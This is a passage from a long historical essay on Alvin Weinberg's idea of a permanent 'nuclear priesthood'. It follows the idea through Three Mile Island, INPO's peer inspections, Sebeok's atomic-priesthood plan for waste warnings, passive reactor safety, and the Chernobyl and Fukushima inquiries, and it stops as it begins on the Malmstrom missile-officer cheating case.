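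With so few people nearby, evacuation would be fairly easy. Weinberg thought it more important that everyone within five miles could learn about radiation, and he suggested that each household might have a detector, like a smoke alarm. He was thinking of towns such as Oak Ridge, where many residents handled radioactivity at work and knew how much was dangerous. Such neighbours would be less likely to panic over a harmless leak and might notice a dangerous one sooner. But most of them would depend on the plant for their wages, so they would hardly be independent, and it would be a mistake to rely on them to monitor the plant for the public.

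Large sites would also help the staff learn. Weinberg argued that a site with many reactors develops an "organizational memory", so a small mishap at one reactor is less likely to recur at another five years later. Guards could protect ten reactors at one site more easily than ten at separate sites. As in the nuclear parks he had proposed in 1972, chemical plants beside the breeders would keep most of the plutonium off the roads. International inspectors could also live on the site. A government that wanted the plutonium for bombs would almost certainly have to expel them first, which would warn everyone else.

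Clustering also has a serious drawback that Weinberg barely discussed. A bad accident at one reactor can make it hard for crews to look after the reactors beside it, as happened at Fukushima in 2011.

*Beyond the Technological Fix* (Weinberg, 1978) gives a further reason for making the sites permanent. Weinberg's examples of institutions that had lasted for centuries were the cathedrals and universities of Europe and the Buddhist temples of Asia. He thought they had lasted because each belonged to a particular, almost hallowed place. He therefore wanted the country to commit to nuclear sites as firmly as it had to its national parks. He knew that nobody could guarantee that the commitment would last, and recalled that Hitler's thousand-year Reich had collapsed in about a decade.

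His favourite example was now the Dutch dikes, a comparison that Kneese had rejected in 1973. Weinberg had visited the Netherlands shortly before the Gatlinburg meeting and learned that a dedicated body of experts had looked after the dikes for about a thousand years, in jobs that tended to be hereditary. This record is good evidence that a skilled occupation can last, but outsiders may find it hard to enter a hereditary one or to complain about it.

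Permanence made some practical problems much easier. A reactor produced up to 50,000 cubic feet of low-level waste a year, which staff could store on the site for a century or so until most of it was harmless. Retiring an old reactor would mean little more than "locking the door". By 1979 Weinberg also thought high-level waste was a lesser problem, because it would be no more hazardous than the uranium it came from after about 1,000 years, rather than the 200,000 years he had spoken of in 1972. He now thought a permanent cadre was needed mainly for the reactors, since one built 500 years later would still hold about 15 billion curies.

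But these conveniences last only while the site is staffed. If a later generation decided to give up nuclear power, it would inherit rows of locked reactors and would have to keep paying people to watch them. At Gatlinburg, Chester Cooper, a colleague at Weinberg's institute, listed ten requirements for an acceptable nuclear system, including that people must be able to turn individual plants, or the whole system, around or off. Weinberg's sites would make nuclear power easier to continue safely but harder to stop, which is uncomfortable for anyone who shares Kneese's concern about leaving later generations a choice.

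### Companies, crews and security

In 1979, 27 of the 41 utilities with reactors had only one reactor. Weinberg doubted that such small operators could maintain the necessary skill and institutional memory. He proposed creating large organisations that would only generate nuclear electricity and sell it to local distributors. These organisations would know enough to supervise the design of their own plants and would depend less on the manufacturers. His example was Ontario Hydro, a single large utility that ran the sites producing about 90 percent of Canada's nuclear power.

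A large owner might also survive a bad accident financially. A damaged reactor has to be looked after, and Weinberg asked what would happen if the accident bankrupted the company responsible for it. He wanted some arrangement to ensure that someone remained responsible, but did not say what it should be. He also left open whether the new organisations should be public or private. He suspected that public authorities were harder to regulate, although many people thought a public operator would care more about safety and less about cost. The AEC's record of regulating its own programme gave him some reason for this suspicion.

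The cadre would work for these organisations. Weinberg compared the superintendent of a nuclear plant with the pilot of a transatlantic Boeing 747, who was similarly responsible for other people's lives. The pilot earned about $100,000 a year, perhaps half the airline president's salary. The superintendent earned $40,000, about a fifth of the utility president's salary. Weinberg blamed utility executives for treating a reactor as just another boiler and paying its staff accordingly. A company that ran only reactors would not be tied to the pay scales of coal plants.

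He also saw that the work is mostly very boring, which makes it hard to attract able people and keep them alert. He suggested higher pay, more status in the community and shorter working hours, and wrote that managers must regard and train operators "as an elite", a word he had not used in the widely quoted 1972 passage. He described how to attract and train this elite in much more detail than how to dismiss its members.

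The security measures would probably be as strict as those at the wartime sites. Weinberg accepted that this meant giving up some freedom for the sake of order, but only within about 5,000 square miles and for the 200,000 or so people who ran the plants. This partly answers Ayres, because the police have less reason to watch the general public if plutonium rarely leaves a guarded site. But Ayres had also predicted informers inside protest groups and mass searches after a theft, and a fence around the site would not prevent either. Strict security can also make a plant less safe if workers become afraid to report faults. The managers at Cimarron made such reports riskier by asking workers about their contacts with newspapers.

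The last two measures on Weinberg's 1979 list were better technology, perhaps including inherently safer reactors, and public acceptance of radiation as an ordinary industrial risk. He thought his other reforms would not save nuclear power without this acceptance. He suggested judging very small doses, whose effects he had already called trans-scientific, by comparing them with natural background radiation.

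### The accident

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor on Three Mile Island. The reactor shut down within seconds, leaving only the decay heat. Backup pumps started, but two closed valves kept their water out of the steam generators until an operator opened them eight minutes later. A relief valve had also opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed, because of a control room light that showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

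The emergency cooling pumps came on automatically, but the operators cut them back because a gauge showed the water level rising in one part of the system, and they had been trained to worry about overfilling it. The leak lasted more than two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived for work had a backup valve closed. By then much of the core was uncovered, and engineers learned years later that about half of it had melted. The containment mostly held, and little radioactive iodine escaped.

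Much of the controversy in 1971 had been about whether emergency cooling would work. At Three Mile Island the pumps worked, and the core would probably have survived if the operators had left them running. But better operators alone would not have been enough. In September 1977 a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as a similar one later did at Three Mile Island, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was at low power and was not damaged. Engineers at the manufacturer saw the danger and recommended new instructions, but these did not reach the Three Mile Island crew.

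This supports Weinberg's argument about memory but weakens the case for his remedy. A larger site would not have helped, because the lesson had been learned by another company in another state.

Weinberg wrote that before the accident he had been "comfortable with the record of nuclear energy". He now thought Rasmussen had probably underestimated the chance of an accident that released a few thousand curies, mainly because of human error. As far as he could tell, the study had not considered the sequence that began with the closed valves. Chauncey Starr of the utilities' research institute estimated even odds of another such accident in every 400 reactor-years. With the 200 reactors the country expected to have by the 1990s, that would mean about one every three years. Weinberg did not expect these accidents to hurt anyone, but he thought they would scare people "out of their wits" and that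 nuclear power could not survive them.

Weinberg had expected Phase I to need only modest reforms, but after the Three Mile Island accident he proposed the full list of reforms for the existing industry. He warned that the nuclear age would otherwise end when the present reactors wore out. In *The future of nuclear energy*, Weinberg (1981) still made any major commitment depend on fewer plant-disabling accidents and on a public able to accept remote risks.

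Weinberg was more optimistic about the operators. He pointed out that people had caused or worsened both Three Mile Island and the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, Alabama, which began with a lighted candle, but that in both cases operators had also used their ingenuity to limit the damage. He accused the more strident opponents of counting only the mistakes. This is partly fair, since someone at Three Mile Island did eventually close the valve. But a plant that needs ingenuity to recover from its crew's mistakes is not very reassuring, and at Three Mile Island the recovery came too late to prevent damage to the core.

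### The Kemeny Commission and the industry's answer

President Carter appointed a commission of twelve, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. According to Physics Today, it blamed "people-related problems and not equipment problems", but did not blame only the operators. It also found poor training, unclear procedures and a failure by organisations to learn from earlier incidents. *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* said that obeying government regulations does not guarantee safety, so the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence". The commission also wanted the regulator to review training programmes periodically and to relicense individual operators in light of recent experience.

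The commissioners thus agreed with Weinberg that reactors need a more professional staff. The industry adopted that part of his plan and mostly ignored his ideas about sites and ownership. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. Every utility with a reactor joined, and each kept its own plants. INPO collects reports of mishaps from all of them and circulates the lessons, so small owners gain some of the experience that Weinberg had expected only large sites to build up. With this system in place, the warning from Ohio would have been much more likely to reach Pennsylvania.

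INPO's main tool is peer inspection. Every two years or so, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends about two weeks at a site. The inspectors watch crews at work, interview people at all levels and compare what they find with INPO's standards, which are stricter than the legal requirements. They discuss the faults they find privately with senior managers. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and keeps the grade confidential.

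The chief executives do learn how their rivals are doing. *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, a trade article from Reliabilityweb, describes an annual conference with a closed session where they see a "forced ranking of best to worst performers". An executive near the bottom has to face colleagues who know it and have reason to care, because a disaster at one plant could ruin them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 study *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared risk. It presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation.

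Insurance adds a financial reason to cooperate. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers damage to the plants and the cost of replacement power. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. INPO membership is legally voluntary, but a company that left would have trouble getting the property insurance that the NRC requires.

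### Has it worked?

American reactors run better than they did in 1980. That year they produced about 56 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power, and by the early 2000s they produced about 90 percent. Emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor per year to fewer than one. These figures measure safety only indirectly, and an owner could raise output for a while by postponing maintenance. But equipment that keeps failing makes a plant both unreliable and dangerous, so the improvement is encouraging.

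The accident record is more direct evidence. About a hundred American reactors ran for the next forty years, or some 4,000 reactor-years, without another core melting. If Starr's estimate had stayed true, there would have been about seven accidents like Three Mile Island on average, and the chance of having none would have been roughly one in a thousand. Either Starr was too pessimistic, which is possible because he was working largely from a single accident, or the plants became much safer.

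It is much harder to say how much of this was due to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, utilities rebuilt control rooms and bought simulators, and in the 1990s competition in electricity markets rewarded owners who kept their reactors running. INPO and these other changes affected the whole industry, so there is no group of American plants without INPO to use as a comparison. A study could at least check whether low grades predicted later trouble, but outsiders would need access to the grades.

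Some safety problems persisted despite INPO and the NRC, and better crews could not make up for equipment that plant owners had not paid for. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that remained unfinished across at least 62 plants. The NRC had marked some of the issues as "resolved" as early as 1978. POGO was campaigning against the NRC, so its tone calls for some caution, but its complaint is specific.

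### Is it a priesthood?

INPO resembles one in several ways. It sets standards for its own occupation, checks whether members meet them, accredits their training and discusses their failings in private. Its board consists mostly of utility executives, so it is overseen by the people whose plants it inspects. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* sums up the lessons of Three Mile Island in four themes taken from Rees, one of which is professionalism.

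The nuclear workforce differs from a priesthood in that outsiders can remove its members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each operator and can withdraw the licence. It can also shut down a plant, which the industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), cannot do. In March 1987 the NRC shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting enough change. Early in 1988 INPO's president complained to the owner's board about the company's management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Peer pressure worked on the executives only after the NRC's shutdown had cut off the plant's income.

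INPO is not proof that an industry can police itself. The utilities accepted strict inspection by colleagues while it was backed by the NRC, a regulator with legal powers. Nobody has tested whether they would have accepted it without the NRC, and the AEC years give reason to doubt that they would have.

INPO's defenders argue, with good reason, that secrecy makes workers more likely to admit mistakes and inspectors more likely to describe them bluntly. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted much of this reasoning in 1992, when it let the NRC withhold safety reports that INPO had given the agency in confidence. Critical Mass, a group founded by Ralph Nader, had requested the reports.

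The secrecy that allows this candour means that people living near the worst plant on the list don't know it is the worst, although every chief executive in the industry does. The NRC now publishes its own assessments of each plant, so the secrecy matters less than it did in the 1980s, but residents still cannot see what the most expert inspectors think. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry has to the protest movements against plants such as Diablo Canyon and Seabrook, whose members had to learn enough engineering to find specific faults. That probably gives the protesters too much credit, but Weinberg himself had praised the cooling hearings for making everyone examine an accident in detail, which outsiders can do only if they have access to the information.

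INPO could probably release grades after several years without making workers much less frank, but the utilities have a reason to resist even that. If an accident at one plant harms every owner, news that a plant is badly run may do the same. The utilities therefore have a shared interest in correcting one another's problems and in keeping those problems private.

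## Guarding waste for millennia and reactors that need less guarding, 1981 to the present

INPO and the NRC can press a company hard while it earns money from a reactor, but they can do nothing about people who come across buried waste thousands of years later, when the companies, the agencies and probably the English language have gone. From 1981 onwards, people who worried about this worked on two remedies. One was to invent an institution that would last longer than any existing one, and the other was to build repositories and reactors that need fewer guardians.

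### Sebeok's atomic priesthood

In 1981 the engineering company Bechtel hired Thomas Sebeok, a Hungarian-born American linguist, as a consultant to the Human Interference Task Force, which advised the federal waste programme on how to keep people from mining or drilling into a sealed repository. According to Progressive Geographies' *Thomas Sebeok, Umberto Eco and the Semiotics of Nuclear Waste* (2025), he wrote his report, *Communication Measures to Bridge Ten Millennia*, in 1984 for the Office of Nuclear Waste Isolation. He had already published an updated text of his 1981 advice, and his *Pandora's Box* (1982) sets out the whole plan.

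The task force was planning for 10,000 years, or about 300 generations. Sebeok called this "clearly an arbitrary limit", since some of the waste stays dangerous for much longer. He worked in semiotics, the study of signs, and began with the reasons a warning might fail. Words and most gestures mean only what some group has agreed they mean. A circle made with thumb and forefinger means "OK" to an American, money in Japan and "worthless" in the south of France. Pictures can mislead too, because a drawing of a crowd could be taken for a fight or a dance. He therefore wanted every warning to combine words, pictures and physical clues, so that a reader who missed one might understand another, and he also considered giving the site a bad smell.

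Sebeok proposed what he called a relay system, in which no single message would have to last 10,000 years. The repository's builders would write the first warning for their children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren, in modern English with familiar pictures. They would also ask people about 250 years later to rewrite it in whatever form they understood best and to pass on the same request.

The interval is sensible, since an English speaker today can read a text from the 1770s but not one from the year 1000. But covering 10,000 years would take 39 renewals. If each had a 98 percent chance of happening, the chance that all 39 happened would be about 45 percent. The message might survive one missed renewal, because later scholars could perhaps decipher the old text, as Champollion deciphered Egyptian hieroglyphs in 1822.

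Sebeok admitted that nobody could make later generations obey the request, so he proposed an "atomic priesthood" of physicists, specialists in radiation sickness, anthropologists, linguists, psychologists and semioticians. It would start a legend about the site and an annual ritual. He called this a "false trail", because most people would stay away out of superstition and only the priesthood would know about the radiation. The priesthood would also make sure that each generation renewed the messages, perhaps by hinting at "supernatural retribution".

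The idea that such a priesthood would choose its own members comes from Sebeok, not Weinberg. Sebeok wrote that membership "would be self-selective over time", which might mean only that suitable people would volunteer. But he also called the priesthood "a self-perpetuating, government-independent committee", so he evidently expected members to pick their successors, and he gave no outside body the power to appoint or dismiss them. He cited a story by the science fiction writer Arsen Darnay as his precedent and did not mention Weinberg in the body of his text.

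People still confuse the two proposals. The Atomic Priesthood Project, a multidisciplinary effort concerned with the care of nuclear waste, credits the idea to Sebeok and Weinberg together. Weinberg's specialists were to keep dangerous machines under control, and in the widely quoted 1972 passage he left open who would choose them. He came closest to Sebeok in an unpublished 1973 paper that took the Catholic Church as a model. Even there, he admired the Church for preserving its doctrine, whereas Sebeok's priests would have spread a doctrine they knew to be false.

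### Objections to the false trail

Susan Garfield, a Jungian psychotherapist in San Francisco, criticized the plan in detail in *"Atomic Priesthood" is Not Nuclear Guardianship* (1994). She argued that Sebeok had assumed ordinary people could not be trusted with the facts. She also argued that exclusive control of information can become a way of holding power over others. Her readers had a recent example in the files that Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, was then releasing on Cold War research that had exposed people to radiation without their knowledge. Garfield liked the relay of messages but wanted trained guardians to look after the sites openly.

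Her objection to the deceit would hold even if every priest were honest and kind. Someone who avoids a hill because they believe it is cursed cannot judge what distance is safe, recognise a leak in the valley below, or tell when the danger has passed. Kneese had complained that later generations could not consent to the waste, and under Sebeok's plan they would not even know about it.

Garfield's own proposal is weaker on the question of time. Her guardians would have to last as long as Sebeok's. She also distrusted deep burial, and a break in the tradition would do much more harm if the waste were still within easy reach.

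The legend also seems unlikely to work. Folklore specialists told Sebeok that the only precedent they knew was the curses on Egyptian tombs, which had not stopped robbers. Garfield cited doubts raised at a conference in Oslo about whether an artificial myth would last without some evidence to support it. A good repository would supply none, because its waste would make nobody nearby ill, and the legend would be most believable where the repository had already failed.

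The legend might also change over time. Darnay's story "Aspic's Mystery" has been cited as a precedent for a priesthood, but its priests have forgotten what the waste is. They worship plutonium and take radiation sickness as a sign of its love.

The task force left the atomic priesthood out of its final report of May 1984. JF Ptak Science Books (2010), a bookseller's blog, quotes in its notes on the report the principle that present society should dispose of its waste in a way that "does not require long-term maintenance". A priesthood working for 10,000 years would have conflicted with that principle.

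### Burial without guardians

In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote a similar idea into its rules for waste disposal. Anyone seeking approval for a repository had to calculate how well it would hold the waste over 10,000 years, and could count on guards and other active controls for no more than the first 100. The agency still asked operators to maintain these controls for as long as practicable, but the repository's safety could not depend on the institutions Weinberg had called for, which would last as long as the hazard.

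Finland has gone furthest in building a repository for spent fuel. Finnish law requires disposal to be safe in the long term without anyone watching the site. The repository, called Onkalo, lies more than 400 metres down in very old bedrock on the island of Olkiluoto. Workers will seal the spent fuel in iron canisters with thick copper shells, lower them into holes in the tunnel floors and pack clay around them. The main danger is groundwater, which could dissolve the waste and carry it upwards. The clay swells when wet and slows the water, while the copper resists corrosion because water at that depth contains almost no oxygen. If a canister fails, any radioactive material that escapes must still pass through the clay and hundreds of metres of rock.

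The case for Onkalo rests on calculation, because nobody can test a canister for 10,000 years. Some researchers in Stockholm have argued that copper corrodes even in water without oxygen. In 2018 a Swedish court took this doubt seriously enough to ask for more evidence about a planned repository of the same design, which the Swedish government did not approve until 2022. The public therefore still depends on specialists, but mainly on their judgment before the tunnels are closed.

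Posiva, the company building Onkalo, applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021. In August 2024 it began a trial run using canisters without spent fuel. The safety authority's review took longer than planned, and at the start of 2026 Posiva was still waiting for the licence. No country had yet put spent fuel from its power stations into a permanent deep repository. Posiva expects to fill the tunnels until about 2120 and then seal them, so even this repository will need competent staff for about a century.

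After that, the main human threat is someone drilling into it by accident. Posiva concedes that nobody can put a probability on this. Engineers sometimes reply that people who can drill that deep will also be able to detect radiation. This is probably true of most societies, but by 1871 drillers at Sperenberg, near Berlin, had gone more than 1,200 metres down, mostly through salt, and nobody discovered radioactivity until 1896. Still, a drill that hit one canister would mainly endanger the people around the rig, and a danger of that size justifies an honest sign but not an invented religion.

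The American government chose truthful warnings for its one deep repository, which opened in New Mexico in 1999. The repository is in salt, like the abandoned project at Lyons, but it takes plutonium-contaminated waste from the weapons programme instead of spent fuel. A 2004 plan for marking it relies mostly on written warnings in several languages.

Guardians matter most before a repository opens, because until then the waste needs continual attention. In 1982 Sebeok cited a newspaper report about West Valley, near Buffalo, where a commercial reprocessing plant had left 560,000 gallons of radioactive liquid in a steel tank. The tank was expected to last forty years, but the liquid would be dangerous for thousands. In four years the estimated cost of turning the liquid into glass had risen from $130 million to almost $500 million. Contractors finished that work in 2002, but the glass is still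 at West Valley because the United States has nowhere to bury it.

### Why Weinberg stopped worrying about waste

By 1979 Weinberg had put waste among the "lesser problems", partly because there is so little of it. He gave a figure of two cubic metres of high-level waste per reactor per year, so the waste from a hundred reactors running for forty years would fill a cube twenty metres on each side. He thought the waste had to be isolated for 1,000 years, and noted that cave paintings had survived for 12,000.

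His best evidence came from Oklo in Gabon, where natural uranium deposits had sustained chain reactions for about 500,000 years. Nearly two billion years later, many of the fission products and almost all of the plutonium had stayed where they formed without anyone guarding them. He called waste "a nuisance for which there are many solutions".

Oklo shows that rock can hold plutonium for long enough, but not how often this happens, because geologists would have found much less evidence of a natural reactor whose remains had washed away.

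Weinberg had good reasons to worry less about the volume of the waste and about the rock, but his figure of 1,000 years is harder to defend. It is plausible only for waste left after reprocessing has removed the plutonium, since plutonium-239 loses only about 3 percent of its atoms in 1,000 years. But the Carter administration halted commercial reprocessing in the United States in 1977, and Finland will bury its fuel whole. Whole spent fuel needs roughly 100,000 years or more to become no more hazardous than the original ore.

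### Reactors that cool themselves

Burying waste does not make a running reactor safer. In 1978 Weinberg thought that better technology could reduce the side effects of nuclear energy but that "a permanent institutional infrastructure will probably also be required". After Three Mile Island he asked whether the industry had the nerve and the money to go back to "Square One" and design a reactor that resisted meltdown. The ordinary pressurised-water reactor had started as a machine small enough to fit in a submarine, and he wrote that its original designers still marvelled that it had become the mainstay of huge power stations.

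Utilities also had financial reasons to hesitate over another reactor of the old kind. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) quotes a 1983 study of the choice facing a utility director. A plant would cost $2 to $3 billion and take 12 to 14 years to build, and an accident elsewhere in the meantime might mean it was never allowed to run. Demand was also growing more slowly than the industry had forecast in 1974. Peak demand rose by 2.9 percent a year over the next decade instead of the predicted 7.6 percent.

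Weinberg's answer was *The Second Nuclear Era*, a 1985 book he wrote with Spiewak and other colleagues at his institute. They argued that nuclear power could make a new start with what they called inherently safe reactors. Engineers now usually speak of passive safety, which comes from physics and design and needs no action by operators.

One of the designs they favoured was a Swedish reactor that no company ever built. In this design, the core sits at the bottom of a large pool of cold water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. The passage between the pool and the core is always open, but while the pumps run normally, a balance of pressures keeps the pool water out. If the pumps stop or the core overheats, the balance is lost and the pool water flows in. The boron stops the chain reaction, and the water carries away the decay heat for about a week. None of this depends on an operator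 noticing the fault or a valve opening.

The other design was a small reactor cooled by helium gas, and its safety depends on its size. Doubling every dimension of a core gives it eight times the volume, and so eight times the decay heat, but only four times the surface. Twice as much heat then has to escape through each square metre. Only a small, slender core can lose its heat to its surroundings before the fuel gets hot enough to fail. The small reactors of the 1950s had the same advantage, before the industry made reactors bigger to save money.

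Engineers have since tested the principle. In April 1986 a team in Idaho switched off the coolant pumps of a small breeder at full power, with its automatic shutdown disabled. The metal expanded as it warmed and let more neutrons escape, so the chain reaction died away by itself, and the reactor was undamaged. In 2023 Chinese engineers cut off the active cooling of a gas-cooled reactor producing 200,000 kilowatts of heat at Shidao Bay, and it cooled down naturally. These tests are far better evidence than anyone had for emergency cooling in 1971, because they used real reactors.

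Large reactors can get part of the benefit. The AP1000, a US design that now runs in China and the state of Georgia, is designed to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident without operators or outside power, mostly by letting water fall from tanks above the core. The crew at Three Mile Island did their worst damage in the first few hours, so this is a great improvement, but the reactor still depends on competent people arriving within three days to refill a tank.

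Passive safety also shifts some of the need for vigilance from operators to designers, factories and inspectors, because even an alert operator can't easily correct a badly made fuel particle or a miscalculated pool. This is probably better for the public, since independent engineers can check a design slowly and in the open before anyone is in danger, while an operator may have only minutes to act. But somebody still has to keep the plant in the condition the designers assumed. It would also take about ten of the small Chinese reactors to replace one ordinary large one, and each needs fuel, guards and inspection.

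### Weinberg's sequel of 1995

Weinberg returned to the bargain in "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy II", which the *Journal of Nuclear Science and Technology* published in 1995. He kept the terms of 1972 and asked whether engineers had supplied unlimited, cheap and clean energy, and whether society had shown the vigilance and stability that large-scale use required. If not, he thought, nuclear power might be about to fail, as the chemist James Conant had predicted in the early 1950s.

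He claimed two successes for the first nuclear era. Ordinary reactors had become economical, since their electricity cost less on average worldwide than electricity from oil, and another 96 were under construction. Breeder reactors had also worked, and could burn about 50 percent of natural uranium, compared with about 2 percent for ordinary reactors.

Weinberg withdrew the promise that breeder reactors would soon be worth building. He pointed out that if uranium ever became expensive enough to make breeders pay, it might also become worthwhile to extract uranium from seawater and burn it in ordinary reactors. Breeders, which had been the main part of what the engineers offered in 1972, might therefore not be needed even for an inexhaustible energy supply. Without them, much less plutonium would have to move between plants, so the custodians would have less to guard.

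Weinberg did not give up on breeders. He compared them to solar energy, which also has expensive equipment and free or nearly free fuel, and he hoped that a molten-salt or gas-cooled breeder might turn out cheaper. He also suggested that a breeder might last 100 years or more instead of the usual 30 to 40, and so produce very cheap energy once its owners had paid for it. A longer life would help with the cost but make vigilance harder, because the staff would eventually be running a machine designed before any of them were born, and its owners would have a strong reason never to shut it down.

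### Molten salt and what is left to guard

Some advocates think the reactor that Weinberg's own laboratory developed would have ended the bargain. In a molten-salt reactor the fuel is dissolved in a hot liquid salt, so there are no solid fuel rods to melt. If the salt overheats, a frozen plug can melt and let the salt drain into tanks where the chain reaction can't continue. The blog Nuclear Green argues that this design both solves the safety problem and burns up the plutonium. It doesn't make the same claim for a rival breeder design from Argonne National Laboratory, because that reactor uses liquid sodium, which burns, and its operators can't remove radioactive gases from the solid fuel while the reactor is running.

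Removing the gases is an advantage because gas that has already left the core can't escape from it in an accident. But this only moves the radioactivity to another part of the plant, where somebody has to contain and cool it. A chemical plant attached to the reactor also needs skilled staff, and armed guards if it separates pure fissile material.

Every reactor design produces fission products, because reactors make energy by splitting atoms. A large power reactor turns about a tonne of heavy atoms into fission products every year, whether its fuel is solid or liquid. Most of the danger from these is gone after about 300 years, although a few, such as technetium-99, last for hundreds of thousands of years. A reader of Nuclear Green commented that the quantities are small and that simple safeguards could contain them even if civilisation collapsed. That may be right once the fission products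 are buried, but the point supports burial as much as it supports molten salt reactors. A country that switched to molten salt would also still have its old spent fuel until it had built reactors and chemical plants to consume it.

Oak Ridge's experimental molten-salt reactor ran from 1965 to 1969, and the staff then left its fuel salt to solidify in the drain tanks. The salt's radiation slowly released fluorine, which combined with uranium to form a gas. In 1994 investigators found that uranium had moved through the pipes and collected in a filter, enough to raise the possibility of an accidental chain reaction. Removing the uranium from the salt took until 2008. The salt stayed in the tanks, and the Department of Energy was still looking after it more than fifty years after the reactor last ran.

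## How nuclear custodians have performed, 1986–2026

Every reactor design so far leaves some work for people, so Weinberg's case still depends on how well people do that work. He assumed that they could stay vigilant, that their institutions would last and that society could trust specialists with the task. By 2026 the world's power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and official inquiries had examined the worst failures. Governments rarely investigate uneventful operation, so the inquiries are much better evidence of how vigilance fails than of how often it fails.

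### Chernobyl

On the night of 26 April 1986, the crew of the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power fell too low during the preparations, and they could not raise it to the planned 700 megawatts of heat. They went ahead at 200, with almost all the control rods out of the core. When they tried to shut the reactor down, its power surged and destroyed it.

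The cooling water in this type of reactor absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled into steam, more neutrons were free to split atoms, and the reaction sped up. The control rods made this worse because, as they entered the core from above, their lower sections pushed water out of the bottom before the absorbing sections arrived. An emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power for the first few seconds, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

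In August 1986 Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the Chernobyl accident by breaking the rules. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency based their first report on this account. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, nuclear professionals elsewhere stressed how different their own reactors were, but endorsed the Soviet account of human error.

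The same advisers revised their view in 1992, concluding that some of the supposed violations had not been violations. No rule forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, for example, though the advisers thought one should have done so. The crew did leave too few rods in the core, but the control room had no convenient display of the number, and nobody had taught them how much it mattered. The advisers still called some of the crew's actions "most ill judged", because the operators had changed the test on the spot, without approval, when the reactor was in an unfamiliar state.

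The new evidence was much worse for the designers. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the fault in the control rods in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes but made none, apparently because specialists widely believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. Soviet experts first acknowledged the fault publicly in 1987. After the accident, the authorities fitted redesigned rods and cut the time needed to insert them to 12 seconds, so they could have fixed the problem earlier.

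Chernobyl counts against the view that a state body of specialists would be safer than companies run for profit. The Soviet nuclear industry had no shareholders, but the advisers found that its regulator was "unable to counter pressures for production". They thought an independent review would surely have exposed the design faults. Soviet secrecy was extreme, though, so the case is weak evidence about how specialists behave in more open countries.

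### Fukushima

Japan was a democracy with a free press and private utilities, one of which, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's grid connection. The three running reactors shut down and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site, which stood ten metres above the sea, and knocked out most of the generators. Without power, the staff could not remove the decay heat, and three cores melted.

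Hydrogen explosions then interrupted the work on neighbouring reactors. Hydrogen from the third reactor also flowed into the fourth reactor's building and exploded there, although that reactor was shut down for inspection. Weinberg's large shared sites would run the same risk, at least if the reactors depended on the same defences against flooding.

The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission to investigate the Fukushima accident. The commission interviewed 1,167 people and could demand documents. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The United States had separated regulation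 from promotion in the 1970s, when it broke up the AEC.

The commission found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA had told the utilities that they did not need to plan for a complete loss of power, then asked them to write a report explaining why this was reasonable. The commission had to use its legal powers to get the evidence because NISA did not answer several requests. TEPCO had treated the tsunami risk mainly as a threat to its operations and its position in lawsuits.

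The commission thought that a lack of expertise had led to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. If an operator employs nearly everyone who understands its plants, the regulator has to ask the operator which rules make sense. Weinberg wanted highly expert people to run reactors, but the public also needs experts who do not work for the operator.

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the commission's chairman, also blamed Japanese culture. He wrote that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same. This seems too generous to TEPCO, because another Japanese company, Tohoku Electric, had built its Onagawa plant almost 15 metres above the sea, and the plant survived the same tsunami. Later studies have tended not to support the commission's suspicion that the earthquake itself had damaged safety equipment, but its findings about NISA do not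 depend on that.

Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, NISA, with a tougher one in 2012 but let TEPCO keep its plants. In a ten-year review, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) recalled an earlier finding that TEPCO's weak governance had made the public wonder whether such companies should generate nuclear power at all. In 2021 the new regulator barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after security failures, including a worker entering the control room with a colleague's pass. It lifted the ban at the end of 2023, and TEPCO restarted a reactor there in early 2026.

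### The missile officers

Weinberg's main evidence that people could stay vigilant was the military priesthood. In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. The base had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). By late March an inquiry had implicated 100 people.

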